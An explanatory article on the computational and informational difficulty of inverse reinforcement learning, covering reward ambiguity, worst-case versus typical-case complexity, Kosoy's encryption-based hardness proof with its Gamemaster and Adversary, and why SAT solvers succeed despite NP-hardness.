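# Worst-case and typical-case complexity in inverse reinforcement learning, and the assumptions about states and actions that make it tractable

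## Inverse reinforcement learning and what "hard" means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Given a series of choices made by a driver, a pilot or a program, an observer assumes that they serve some goal and looks for a reward function (a numerical description of the goal) that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is known and the problem is to find good behaviour.

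Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the IRL problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost it minimizes, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utilities from choices. Stuart Russell raised the problem for machine learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published three algorithms for it. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe later applications including teaching a helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's flights and predicting taxi routes. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published use so far fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google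 Maps trips.

Theorists have proved that inferring a reward can take impossible amounts of data or computation. These theorems are compatible with the existence of systems that infer rewards in practice, but explaining why requires being precise about what "hard" means.

### A grid with a hidden goal

Ng and Russell tried their method on a 5-by-5 grid. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a reconstruction of the work by the programmer Shaz-5, the agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right square, where it stays. It can move in the four compass directions, but on 30% of moves it goes in a random direction instead.

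This grid is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of choice over time. An MDP has a state space, the set of possible situations (here 25 squares, so S = 25), and an action space, the set of available choices (four moves, so A = 4). Transition probabilities specify where each move leads. A reward function assigns a number to each move in each square; here moving into the corner earns 1 and every other move earns 0. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

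A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy picks one move for each square, so the grid has 4 to the power 25 deterministic policies, about 1.1 quadrillion. The value of a policy from a given state is the total reward the agent can expect by following it from there. To keep that total finite, theorists either stop after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, or multiply rewards by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ = 0.9 and there are no random moves, a policy that takes a shortest route to the corner has a value from the start of 0.9 to the seventh power, about 0.48, because the reward comes on the eighth move, after seven steps of delay. A detour of two moves lowers the value to about 0.39. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

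The grid problem can be solved quickly despite its quadrillion candidates. The usual method guesses a value for every square, then repeatedly recomputes each square's value from those of the squares it leads to. According to Rawat and Rust, one such sweep takes roughly A × S² arithmetic operations, which for the grid comes to 2,500. Each sweep shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, so 66 sweeps cut it to a thousandth of what it was, for a total of about 165,000 operations. A laptop does that in well under a second. The number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends on whether the problem has structure that lets the solver avoid examining the answers one by one.

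### Many rewards, one behaviour

In IRL, the learner has the MDP without its reward, plus either the policy of the observed agent, conventionally called "the expert", or a record of its moves. Suppose the expert walks four squares up and four squares right to reach a corner. A reward of 1 for entering the corner explains the walk, and so does a reward of 5. The walk is also consistent with a penalty of 1 for every move made before reaching the corner, or a reward of 1 for each move that matches what the expert would do in that square. Even a reward of zero everywhere explains it, because every policy is then optimal, as Jordan Alexander pointed out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

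These candidate rewards are all consistent with the expert's walk but differ in almost everything else they imply. If a wall blocks the expert's route, an agent rewarded for reaching the corner goes around it, while an agent rewarded for copying the expert's moves can bump into the wall forever, collecting a reward of 1 each time. The zero reward gives no prediction. Cao and colleagues stress that forecasting behaviour under new conditions requires a reward that does more than reproduce old behaviour.

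One response is to stop looking for a single answer. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal (they limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1). For an MDP with a horizon, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what its members look like. With the signs as Metelli and colleagues give them, a reward for taking action a in state s at step h is feasible exactly when it has the form

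$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')] - c_h(s,a),$$

where s′ is the next state, V is any assignment of numbers to states and steps (zero after the last step), and c is a penalty, zero for actions the expert takes and anything from zero upwards for actions it avoids. The reason is a cancellation. Add up the V terms along any route and each one enters once with a plus and once with a minus, until only the number for the starting state remains. That number is the same for every policy. Policies can differ only in the penalties they incur, and the expert incurs none.

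Setting every V and every c to zero gives the zero reward. A stricter definition can exclude it but still allow other uninformative rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers only non-negative rewards that sum to one, which rules out the zero reward. But a reward of 1/100 for each of the grid's 100 pairs of square and move meets these conditions and is just as uninformative.

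Cao and colleagues measured the ambiguity by counting how many numbers in the reward function remain free once the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. They assumed that the agent chooses better actions more often, but not always the best one, and that the observer knows how random it is. On the grid, the reward function consists of 100 numbers, one for each of the four actions in each of the 25 squares. The policy provides only 75 independent probabilities, three per square, because the four probabilities in a square must sum to one. That leaves 25 numbers free, one for each square. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the count already assumes full knowledge of the policy. But also observing the same agent, with the same reward, under another discount factor or sufficiently different transition probabilities can determine the reward up to an added constant. A perfectly optimal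 agent reveals less than this noisy one, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much.

### Information, data and computation

Reward ambiguity is a shortage of information that even unlimited demonstrations and an infinitely fast computer would not fix. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) point out in *Reward Compatibility* that infinitely many rewards fit the expert's demonstrations, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

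A shortage of data is a separate problem. One noise-free walk across the grid shows the expert's choice in eight squares and leaves sixteen others, besides the goal, unobserved. More demonstrations do help here, provided some start from other squares. Sample complexity is the amount of data a method needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence, and theorists have proved lower bounds on it that rise with the number of states and actions. Even when enough data would settle the answer, the number of demonstrations needed may be too large to collect.

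IRL can also be hard because of computation, the number of steps needed to turn the data into an answer. Arora and Doshi treat this as a separate challenge from ambiguity and note that the computation needed tends to grow disproportionately with the size of the problem. This is partly because many IRL methods solve an entire planning problem for each guess at the reward.

The grid shows how much these difficulties can differ. Suppose the reward depends only on the square, which leaves 25 unknowns, and the observer knows the expert's whole policy. Ng and Russell proved that the policy is optimal exactly when, in every square, the expert's move is worth at least as much as any other move, assuming the expert's policy is followed afterward. Because the policy is fixed, these values are weighted sums of the 25 unknown rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality. There are 75 inequalities,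 one for each of the three rejected moves in each of the 25 squares. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under linear constraints, handles a system of that size easily.

The computation is therefore trivial, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because even the zero reward satisfies all 75 inequalities. Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that satisfy them by preferring those that separate the expert's moves as widely as possible from the next-best moves, and they added a preference for small rewards. They rightly called these preferences heuristics, because they select an answer without providing evidence that the expert has that reward in mind. A faster computer wouldn't provide that evidence either. Other reward-learning problems are hard because of the computation itself, including a family that theorists built with tools from cryptography.

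### Worst cases and other cases

A claim that a problem is hard must also specify which instances it covers. Consider a teacher putting 1,000 exam papers in alphabetical order. One method, quicksort, takes the top paper, splits the rest into names that come before it and names that come after it, then repeats this on each pile. If the stack is already in order, each split leaves all the remaining papers in one pile, and the teacher makes 499,500 comparisons. This is the method's worst-case complexity, the number of comparisons needed for the hardest stack of that size. If the teacher shuffles the stack thoroughly first, the expected number is about 11,000. This is the average-case complexity, the number of comparisons averaged over a stated probability distribution, here one in which all orders are equally likely. For n papers, the worst case grows with n squared and the average with n log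 n, which is one of the standard contrasts in *From Worst-Case to Smoothed Complexity in Continuous Optimization* (2026).

But teachers don't shuffle their papers. If pupils sit in register order and hand in their work row by row, the stacks are nearly alphabetical, which is close to the worst case for quicksort. Typical-case complexity means, informally, the amount of computation needed for the problems people actually have, and nobody has written down a distribution for those. It can be far from average-case complexity. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012) gives a general reason for caution about averages: random instances tend to share very special properties. For example, in a shuffled stack of 1,000 papers, the number of pairs in the wrong order is almost always within a few per cent of 250,000, while a stack collected row by row may have 300.

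Suppose the teacher sorts by taking the papers one at a time and sliding each back past any names that come later in the alphabet. If k pairs are in the wrong order, this takes at most n − 1 + k comparisons, which is 1,299 for the stack from the desks. A bound like this, stated in terms of a measurable property of the particular problem, is called instance-dependent. The introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* (2020) describes a mature field that studies how an algorithm's performance depends on features of the input other than its size. Such bounds require no assumptions about where the problems come from, but somebody has to measure k or have grounds for thinking it is small.

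NP-hardness, the most common standard of computational difficulty, is a worst-case notion. Suppose a school must fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two at once. A proposed timetable can be checked quickly by going down the list of pupils and looking for clashes, but finding one that works may take much longer. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. "Quickly" here means in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. The three-slot timetable problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved that none does.

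With two slots instead of three, the problem is easy. A scheduler can start by putting any exam in the first slot. Every exam that shares a pupil with it must go in the second, every exam that shares a pupil with one of those must go in the first, and so on until every exam is placed or two exams in the same slot share a pupil. The theorem about three slots doesn't apply to a school with two.

A worst-case hardness theorem implies that, if no fast methods exist for NP-hard problems, any method that always answers correctly must be slow on some members of the class as problem size grows. The theorem doesn't specify which members these are or how often they occur. It also can't classify a single fixed problem, such as the 5 by 5 grid, as hard or easy, because a program could store the answer and print it immediately. A hardness result for a broad class need not hold for a narrower class within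 it, or for a version of the task that accepts approximate answers.

Planning itself supplies an example with numbers. Rawat and Rust cite a theorem that Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 for MDPs whose states and choices vary continuously. With $d_s$ state variables and $d_c$ choice variables, the worst-case cost of computing values to within an error ε grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2d_s + d_c},$$

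and this holds for every possible algorithm. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 the bracket equals 100. One state variable and one choice variable then give a million, and four state variables and one choice variable give a one followed by eighteen zeros (both up to a constant factor). Yet Rawat and Rust add that problems with special structure may escape the bound, for instance those in which the agent picks from a short list of options.

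A real problem can still be one of the hard cases, as the teacher's tidy stack is for quicksort. A good worst-case guarantee also doesn't settle which method to use, because *Instance-Optimality of Single-Pair Personalized PageRank* (2026) warns that algorithms designed for the worst case may do very poorly on the easy instances that come up in practice. A hardness theorem for IRL can therefore be true even though a system works on real problems, and the useful question is which features of those problems keep them away from the hard cases.

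## A cryptographic proof that learning a reward can be intractable

Around 2016, the AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy posted a short proof, *IRL is hard*, on an online forum. She assumed that secure public-key encryption exists and described an environment in which the expert's goal depends on one unknown bit, which the expert uses in every episode. A learner that watches the expert and then takes over cannot, in any feasible amount of computing time, do better than one that ignores the expert and guesses.

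The learner only has to decide which of two possible reward functions is true, and a single episode contains enough information to do so. The difficulty comes entirely from the computation needed to extract that information, not from reward ambiguity.

### Sealed messages and parities

Public-key encryption uses pairs of keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but unscrambling it takes the private key, which the owner keeps. Kosoy uses an idealized scheme called a trapdoor permutation. Its messages are strings of n binary digits, and under a given key each message has exactly one scrambled form, also n digits long.

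Publishing the scrambled form of a message is therefore like putting the message on the table in a sealed envelope. The sender can't swap it for another message later. She can open it by announcing the message, because anyone can scramble the announced message with the public key and check that the result matches. An outsider who wants to look inside without her help can try every possible message, but if n is 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them, and a computer that tried a trillion per second would need 40 billion years. (Real schemes use longer strings, because faster attacks than this exist.)

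The proof also uses the inner product of two bit strings, which is 0 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For example, 1011 and 1100 share a 1 only in the first position, so their inner product is 1. The strings 1011 and 1001 share a 1 in the first and last positions, so their inner product is 0.

Kosoy needed one bit of information that outsiders can't guess about an encrypted message. Not every bit qualifies, because a scheme can protect a message as a whole and still leak facts about it. In RSA, for example, anyone can compute a quantity called the Jacobi symbol of the message from its encrypted form. The inner product of the message and a random string is safer. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that anyone who could predict this inner product noticeably better than a coin toss, given the encrypted message and the random string,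 could also recover the whole message. Nobody can do that quickly if the encryption is secure.

### One episode

Kosoy calls the expert the Teacher. The environment contains a program called the Gamemaster, which has access to the secret bit α. The reward has three parts. The episode described below includes only the first, which is enough to show how the secret stays hidden.

1. The Gamemaster generates two key pairs and publishes both public keys, b₁ and b₂.
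2. The teacher picks two messages at random, x₁ and x₂, scrambles each with its own key, and publishes the scrambled forms y₁ and y₂.
3. The Gamemaster unscrambles both messages and tosses a coin that nobody else sees. It then publishes two challenge strings, t₁ and t₂. If the coin lands heads, it picks them at random from the pairs for which the inner products t₁·x₁ and t₂·x₂ differ. If it lands tails, it picks them at random from the pairs for which both inner products equal 1 − α, the opposite of the secret.
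4. The teacher opens one of the two messages by publishing it.

The teacher earns 1 point for opening a message honestly and a second point if the inner product of that message with its challenge equals the secret. If square brackets stand for 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false, and the teacher opens message i by publishing x, this part of the reward is

$$r_1 = [\,e(x,b_i)=y_i\,]\,\bigl(1+[\,t_i\cdot x=\alpha\,]\bigr),$$

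where e(x, b) is the scrambled form of x under the public key b.

Suppose the messages have four digits, the secret is 1, and the teacher has sealed 1011 and 0110. After heads, the Gamemaster might publish the challenges 1100 and 0111, which give inner products of 1 and 0. The teacher knows both messages, so it can compute both bits and open the first message, whose bit matches the secret, to earn 2 points. After tails, the challenges might be 1001 and 0111, which both give 0. Either message then has the wrong bit, so the teacher earns 1 point whichever it opens, and its average over heads and tails is 3/2.

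A player who takes over without knowing the secret also earns 1 point after tails. After heads, one message earns 2 points and the other earns 1, but the player can't tell which is which, so they earn 3/2 on average. Averaged over the coin flip, this player earns 5/4 points per episode on this part of the reward, a quarter of a point less than a player who knows the secret.

### What the learner can see

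The learner sees the public keys, the scrambled messages, the challenges and the message that the teacher opens. As always in IRL, it doesn't see the reward. If it did, it could tell from a reward of 2 that the opened message carried the secret bit. The learner can compute the inner product for the opened message but not for the sealed one.

| Secret | Coin | Bit of the opened message | Bit of the sealed message | Teacher's reward |
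|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | heads | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | tails | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | heads | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For either value of the secret, the opened bit is 0 in half of the episodes and 1 in the other half, so counting opened bits is useless however long the learner watches. The opened bit equals the secret whenever the coin lands heads, so a learner who knew how the coin had landed would know the secret. But the only difference between heads and tails is whether the two bits differ or match, and checking that requires the bit of the message that the teacher left sealed.

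In every row of the table, that encrypted bit is the opposite of the secret. Each episode gives the learner a fresh encrypted copy of the answer.

More copies don't help a learner with limited time. *IRL is hard* covers this step in one sentence, but a standard argument from cryptography fills in the details. Suppose a fast learner could tell a record of q episodes with secret 0 from a record of q episodes with secret 1. If we replace the episodes in the first record one at a time with episodes from the second, some replacement must account for at least 1/q of the total change in the learner's answers. At that replacement, the learner is detecting a change in a single encrypted bit. It could therefore be used to predict inner products better than chance, which Goldreich and Levin's theorem rules out if the encryption is secure.

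A learner with unlimited time needs only one episode. It can try every message until it finds the one whose scrambled form matches the sealed envelope, then compute that message's inner product with the challenge and flip the result.

The Gamemaster and the teacher draw the keys and messages at random, and the learner fails on almost all draws. The problem is therefore hard on average within this environment, which is a stronger result than NP-hardness would provide. But the environment itself is a worst case, since Kosoy designed it to defeat the learner.

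### The Adversary

The argument relies on a teacher who draws messages at random and who also chooses at random when both bits are the same. The first part of the reward doesn't require this randomness, but a teacher who made predictable choices would reveal the secret. Suppose the teacher opens the first message whenever the two bits match. The teacher then opens the second message only after heads. In the quarter of episodes where the learner sees the second message opened, the visible bit is the secret. A teacher who sealed the same two messages every time would also reveal the secret, because the learner would soon have seen both.

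The other two parts of the reward penalize such habits. Kosoy adds a second program to the environment, the Adversary, whose aim is to make the teacher's reward as low as possible. After the Gamemaster publishes the public keys, and before the teacher publishes anything, the Adversary privately places two bets. For the first, it selects some of the 2n digits in the two scrambled messages and predicts whether the number of 1s among them will be even or odd. The teacher loses a point if the prediction is right. For the second, it predicts which message the teacher will open. The teacher loses a point if this prediction is right and the opened bit is not the secret. In symbols,

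$$r_2 = -[\,s\cdot y_1y_2=g\,], \qquad r_3 = -\bigl(1-[\,t_i\cdot x=\alpha\,]\bigr)\,[\,i=h\,],$$

where y₁y₂ is the two scrambled messages written one after the other, s marks the selected digits, g is the predicted parity and h is the predicted message.

Against a teacher who randomizes, the first bet succeeds half the time and lowers the teacher's expected total by 1/2. The second bet can lower the total only after tails, and then succeeds half the time, so it lowers the expected total by another 1/4. This leaves the teacher with an expected total of 3/2 − 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. A teacher who usually opens the first message when the bits match makes the second bet easier to win. If the teacher always seals the same messages, the Adversary can scramble them in advance with the public keys and win the first bet every time.

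The penalties also make knowing the secret more valuable. A player that guesses will open a message with the wrong bit in three quarters of the episodes and is penalized in half of those, for an average penalty of 3/8. Its expected total is 5/4 − 1/2 − 3/8 = 3/8, half the teacher's.

Kosoy concludes that the teacher's best strategy is "essentially unique", meaning that no fast observer could distinguish it from any other strategy that does as well. This claim needs a correction to the rules, which allow the Adversary to select no digits and predict an even count. That choice wins every time, so it gives the teacher no reason to randomize. Requiring the Adversary to select at least one digit fixes the problem.

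A second gap is harder to close. The teacher could keep redrawing its messages until the inner product of y₁ and y₂ equals the secret, which takes about two tries. The learner could then compute the secret from the two scrambled messages. Whichever digits the Adversary selects, its chance of winning the first bet would stay within about 2⁻ⁿ of a half, so the teacher would lose almost no reward. A teacher interested only in its own reward has no reason to do this. The result therefore holds for the randomizing teacher that Kosoy describes, but the Adversary can't force every near-optimal teacher to behave that way.

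### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, which nobody has proved. Such encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse on typical inputs. Lecture notes from MIT report that most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but that proving it would take more than proving that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. A proof about NP-hard problems would only establish that hard instances exist, whereas cryptography requires a way to produce them on demand. Kosoy adds that if one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't, a version of her result still holds, but with an environment that takes a lot of computation to compute.

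The theorem also concerns what happens as n grows. When messages have only four binary digits, the learner can try all sixteen. In general, it may watch any number of episodes and compute for any number of steps, provided that both are bounded by a fixed power of n. The teacher and the environment have the same kind of limit, and the teacher's only computational advantage is knowing what it sealed, so the learner's failure doesn't depend on the expert having unlimited computing power.

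This result is compatible with Ng and Russell's quick calculation because their problem has only one unknown for each of the grid's 25 squares. In Kosoy's environment, each state includes whole messages, and the number of possible messages doubles with every extra binary digit. A short program can describe the environment, but a table of its states would be far too large to write down. Parts of the state, including the private keys and the coin, are also hidden from the players.

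The environment must also depend on the teacher's goal. The Gamemaster uses the secret when it picks the challenges after tails. If it picked both challenges at random instead, at least one of the two bits would equal the secret in three quarters of the episodes, and the teacher would open a message with that bit whenever it could. The learner would then see the secret bit 75% of the time, so after a hundred episodes it could choose the more frequent bit and almost certainly be right. The real Gamemaster removes this bias by choosing challenges so that the teacher fails in exactly half of the episodes.

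The proof also assumes that the learner is passive and that the teacher makes no effort to inform it. In cooperative IRL (CIRL), by contrast, the teacher and the learner share the goal, and the teacher can choose actions for what they reveal. A reader of Kosoy's post suggested that the teacher could agree to signal the secret through its choice of which message to open, sacrificing the reward of one episode. If the Adversary doesn't anticipate the signal, the teacher loses 3/8 of a point, which the learner recovers in the first episode it controls.

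Kosoy accepts that a teacher might give something up to send such a signal, but she doubts this would work with people. The human would have to watch the learner and adapt a communication protocol to it, which she thinks is too much to ask of a fallible operator. She also argues that people can't transmit their preferences in a code because they can't state them formally, and learning from behaviour was appealing because it wouldn't require them to.

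### Taking turns in control

A passive learner sees only one of the two bits in each episode. A learner who acts in the teacher's place seals both messages itself, so it can compute both bits. If they match, the coin landed tails and both bits are the opposite of the secret. The learner therefore has an even chance of discovering the secret in each episode it acts, and after ten such episodes the chance that it still doesn't know is less than one in a thousand. The basic construction protects the secret while the learner watches and when it first takes over, but not over many episodes of acting.

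Kosoy closes this loophole with a rule that the coin lands heads whenever the learner is in control. The two bits then always differ, whatever the secret is, and the learner gains nothing by acting. It averages 3/2 on the first part of the reward, while a player who knew the secret would get 2. The result then holds even if the teacher and the learner trade places repeatedly, but the Gamemaster can apply the rule only if it knows who is playing.

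The proof fails if the environment can't detect who is in control, because the rule is then unavailable. Kosoy proposes to exploit this by letting the learner decide at random who acts, while the environment receives only the actions. The learner would switch among four kinds of episode: acting as a teacher with secret 0 would, acting as a teacher with secret 1 would, handing control to the real teacher, and playing as well as its current knowledge allowed. Since the environment couldn't be designed to treat these episodes differently, comparing their outcomes should gradually reveal which imitation matches the teacher. Kosoy adds that the learner could eventually outperform the teacher, which a pure imitator can't do.

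The even chance per episode shows that this works in the environment with the two envelopes. In *IRL is hard*, Kosoy also calls it likely that some fast learner would have good guarantees in every environment whose behavior doesn't depend on who is in control. She sketches this claim without proving it and leaves the details to future work. She points out that hiding the switch completely is impossible in practice, because the random number generator and the switching device are part of the world. An approximation might be enough, and her example is a Twitter account that either a person or an AI may be running at any moment.

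Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for a related arrangement, in which the learner can at any step delegate its choice of action to an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward. If the true situation is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and the advisor is reliable enough, a learner that plans over a long enough future obtains nearly all of the achievable reward without delegating very often. According to a reader's summary of the argument, the number of delegations over t steps grows roughly as t to the power 2/3, or about 10,000 for a million steps, up to a constant factor.

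This proof covers very general environments, but it doesn't complete the earlier sketch. Kosoy describes the assumption about the advisor as unrealistically strong, since the advisor has to become more reliable as the planning period lengthens. The analysis also doesn't limit the learner's computing time, and a learner without such limits could have broken the encryption anyway. Kosoy's later work on delegation, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2019), proves a guarantee for environments where some mistakes are irreversible, but there the learner sees the reward directly and has no goal to infer. These results leave open whether a learner with realistic computing power can always recover the goal by taking turns unseen.

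## Whether hard cases are rare in practice

Kosoy's theorem shows that every fast learner fails in the same specially built environment. Readers of *IRL is hard* disputed how much this matters. One commenter agreed that learning methods need guarantees for realistic environments, but argued that computational complexity blocks people in practice only when an opponent has deliberately made the problem hard, as in cryptography. The commenter gave two examples of NP-hard problems that people handle in practice. Engineers routinely solve useful cases of SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. People who plan routes are content with approximate answers to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities.

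Kosoy replied that people constantly run into computational hardness. A device that solved every SAT problem quickly would, she wrote, almost fully automate electronic and mechanical design, automate mathematical proof, solve protein folding and make it trivial to train neural networks. She also argued that approximate answers may not be good enough for values, and that a theorem about average cases shows that hard instances are not exceptional. In AI safety, she added, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the bad case is exceptional.

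Her list of blocked problems has held up only in part. DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the structures of many proteins accurately. Engineers train neural networks with billions of parameters, although Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-unit network is NP-hard in the worst case. Neither advance required a device that solves every instance. On the other hand, accurate prediction of protein structure took about fifty years even though no adversary was choosing hard proteins, though it's hard to say how much of that delay was due to computation.

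### Why SAT solvers work

The school timetable with three exam slots can be written as a SAT problem. Each pair of exam and slot has a variable that is true if the exam goes in that slot. One clause of the formula is "maths is in slot 1, or in slot 2, or in slot 3". If a pupil takes both maths and physics, another is "maths is not in slot 1, or physics is not in slot 1". The solver has to find true and false values for the variables that satisfy every clause at once, or prove that there are none.

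Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a method from the mid-1990s. The solver guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences. For example, if maths is in slot 1, physics can't be. When the consequences contradict each other, the solver works out which guesses caused the contradiction, records a new clause forbidding that combination, and backs up. A new clause with three variables lets the solver skip an eighth of all possible assignments. According to *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017), these solvers routinely handle real-world formulas with millions of variables, but often find much smaller benchmark formulas very hard.

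Formulas can be hard without an adversary, as *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) explains for formulas whose clauses are picked at random. Whenever CDCL finds that a formula has no solution, the clauses it has learned amount to a proof in a logical system called resolution, whose only rule infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". The solver's running time can't be shorter than the shortest such proof, and for a certain range of clauses per variable, almost every random formula without a solution has only exponentially long proofs. The commenter's claim that complexity matters only in adversarial settings is therefore wrong, at least for the solvers the commenter had in mind. A cleverer kind of solver might still solve these formulas quickly. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) reports that researchers believe random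 formulas are hard for every method at some numbers of clauses per variable, but that no theorem confirms it.

Random formulas are hard and industrial ones are often easy, which suggests that industrial formulas have some helpful structure. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) proposes a candidate based on a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. In industrial formulas, but not random ones, the points fall into communities, with many lines inside each and few between them, as one might expect from a chip made of separate modules.

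But Mull and colleagues proved that SAT stays NP-hard even for formulas with excellent community structure. They start from any formula and add one new variable x and, for every pair of old variables y and z, the clause "x or y or z". Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the enlarged formula has a solution exactly when the original did, and every variable now shares a clause with every other. They then make twenty copies that have no variables in common. The combined formula is no easier to solve than the original, but each copy is a perfect community, and modularity, the usual measure of community structure, is at least 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 out of a possible 1.

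This construction is artificial, so Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas with built-in communities, which other researchers had proposed to imitate industrial ones. CDCL almost always needs exponential time on such formulas if they have no solution and few communities relative to the number of variables, even when modularity is high. Experiments suggested that the same holds with many more communities.

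*On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) refined the idea by looking for communities within communities, and its measures predict running times much better than earlier ones did. The paper still treats the reason for the solvers' success as an open question. SAT solvers are good evidence that a problem can be NP-hard in general but manageable in most of its uses. They don't show that IRL problems have the same helpful structure, since nobody has fully identified that structure.

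Failures are also easier to detect in a SAT solver than in a reward learner. Anyone can check a solver's solution by substituting the values into the formula, and if the formula is too hard, the solver visibly runs out of time. A learner that infers the wrong reward may give no sign of the error. In Kosoy's environment, both values of the secret fit everything that a fast learner can compute from the demonstrations. Engineers can safely use a SAT solver without knowing why it works, but that is riskier with a method whose errors are hard to detect.

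### When approximate answers are good enough

If the cities in a travelling salesman problem are points on a flat map, fast methods can find a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest. But if the distances can be arbitrary numbers, no fast method can guarantee a tour within even a thousand times the shortest, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. For example, the distance could be 1 between cities joined by a direct road and enormous between all other pairs. If some tour then uses only direct roads, any tour within a thousand times the shortest must also use only direct roads, and finding such a tour is NP-hard. The commenter's example therefore depends on geometry as well as on a tolerance for error.

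Kosoy pointed out that theorists have also proved limits on approximation. For example, if each clause of a formula contains three different variables, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing noticeably more than seven eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. But his theorem is also about the worst case, so it can't show that approximation fails on typical problems.

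Her other objection was that small errors in an account of human values may do great damage. A delivery round that is 2% too long wastes only about 2% of the fuel. But under what Kosoy calls the fragility of value thesis, a future optimized for values that omit one important component could be worth almost nothing.

Small errors in a learned reward are harmless if they are small for every action in every state, but can be dangerous if they are small only in some. Suppose the learned reward is always within ε of the true reward. Over H steps, the total reward for any policy is then off by at most Hε, so the policy that looks best under the learned reward falls short of the true best by at most 2Hε. With rewards between −1 and 1, an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, the loss is at most 2 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

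The guarantee no longer holds if the learned reward is accurate only where the expert went. Suppose a delivery driver never cuts across a school playground, and the learned reward assigns no penalty to doing so, though the true penalty is 1,000. The learned reward is right about everything the driver did, but a planner that finds the shortcut will take it. Demonstrations mostly provide this limited accuracy, so Kosoy's concern is reasonable. But the penalty is missing because the demonstrations contain too little information, so the example doesn't show that computational hardness is common.

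In her own environment, computation does limit approximation. The learner needs a single bit, which is either right or wrong, so a fast learner cannot give an approximate answer instead.

### What Impagliazzo and Levin proved

Kosoy based her argument about averages on *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990). She wrote that if cryptography is possible, there are almost uniform distributions under which NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are also in NP) are hard on average. She concluded that hard instances aren't very special and that a problem has to be special to avoid them.

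The theorem concerns pairs of an NP problem and a probability distribution on its instances. A distribution is samplable if a fast randomized program can generate instances from it. It is computable, a stricter condition, if a fast program can also calculate the total probability of all instances up to a given one in dictionary order. The uniform distribution is computable. The output distribution of a secure pseudorandom generator is samplable but not computable.

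Impagliazzo and Levin proved that some NP problem with a computable distribution is at least as hard on average as every NP problem with a samplable distribution, meaning one whose instances a fast program can generate. So if a fast program can generate hard instances of any NP problem, drawing instances of a suitable problem uniformly at random also produces hard ones.

Impagliazzo and Levin's proof considers a program that turns coin tosses into hard instances. If an instance is still hard for someone who sees the tosses, then the tosses themselves are uniformly random inputs to a hard problem. If seeing the tosses makes the instance easy, then recovering the tosses from the instance must be hard. Impagliazzo and Levin then use random hash functions to scramble and compress the instance until it looks nearly uniform, without making it much easier.

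Secure encryption provides hard instances of the kind the theorem needs, so Kosoy's premise is correct for certain NP-complete problems, but her conclusion doesn't follow. According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, if any samplable distribution produces hard NP instances, then every NP-hard problem is hard under some samplable distribution, but that distribution is very unnatural. If the distribution is uniform instead, the problem is artificial. Their main example is the problem of deciding whether a randomly chosen program, which may make guesses as it runs, can accept a randomly chosen input within a set number of steps. They add that the theory offers little when both the problem and the distribution are natural. Both would be natural for IRL in a hospital or on a road. Impagliazzo and Levin themselves write that the worst cases of NP-complete problems "may be extremely rare" and that researchers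 have found methods that are fast on average for a great many of these problems.

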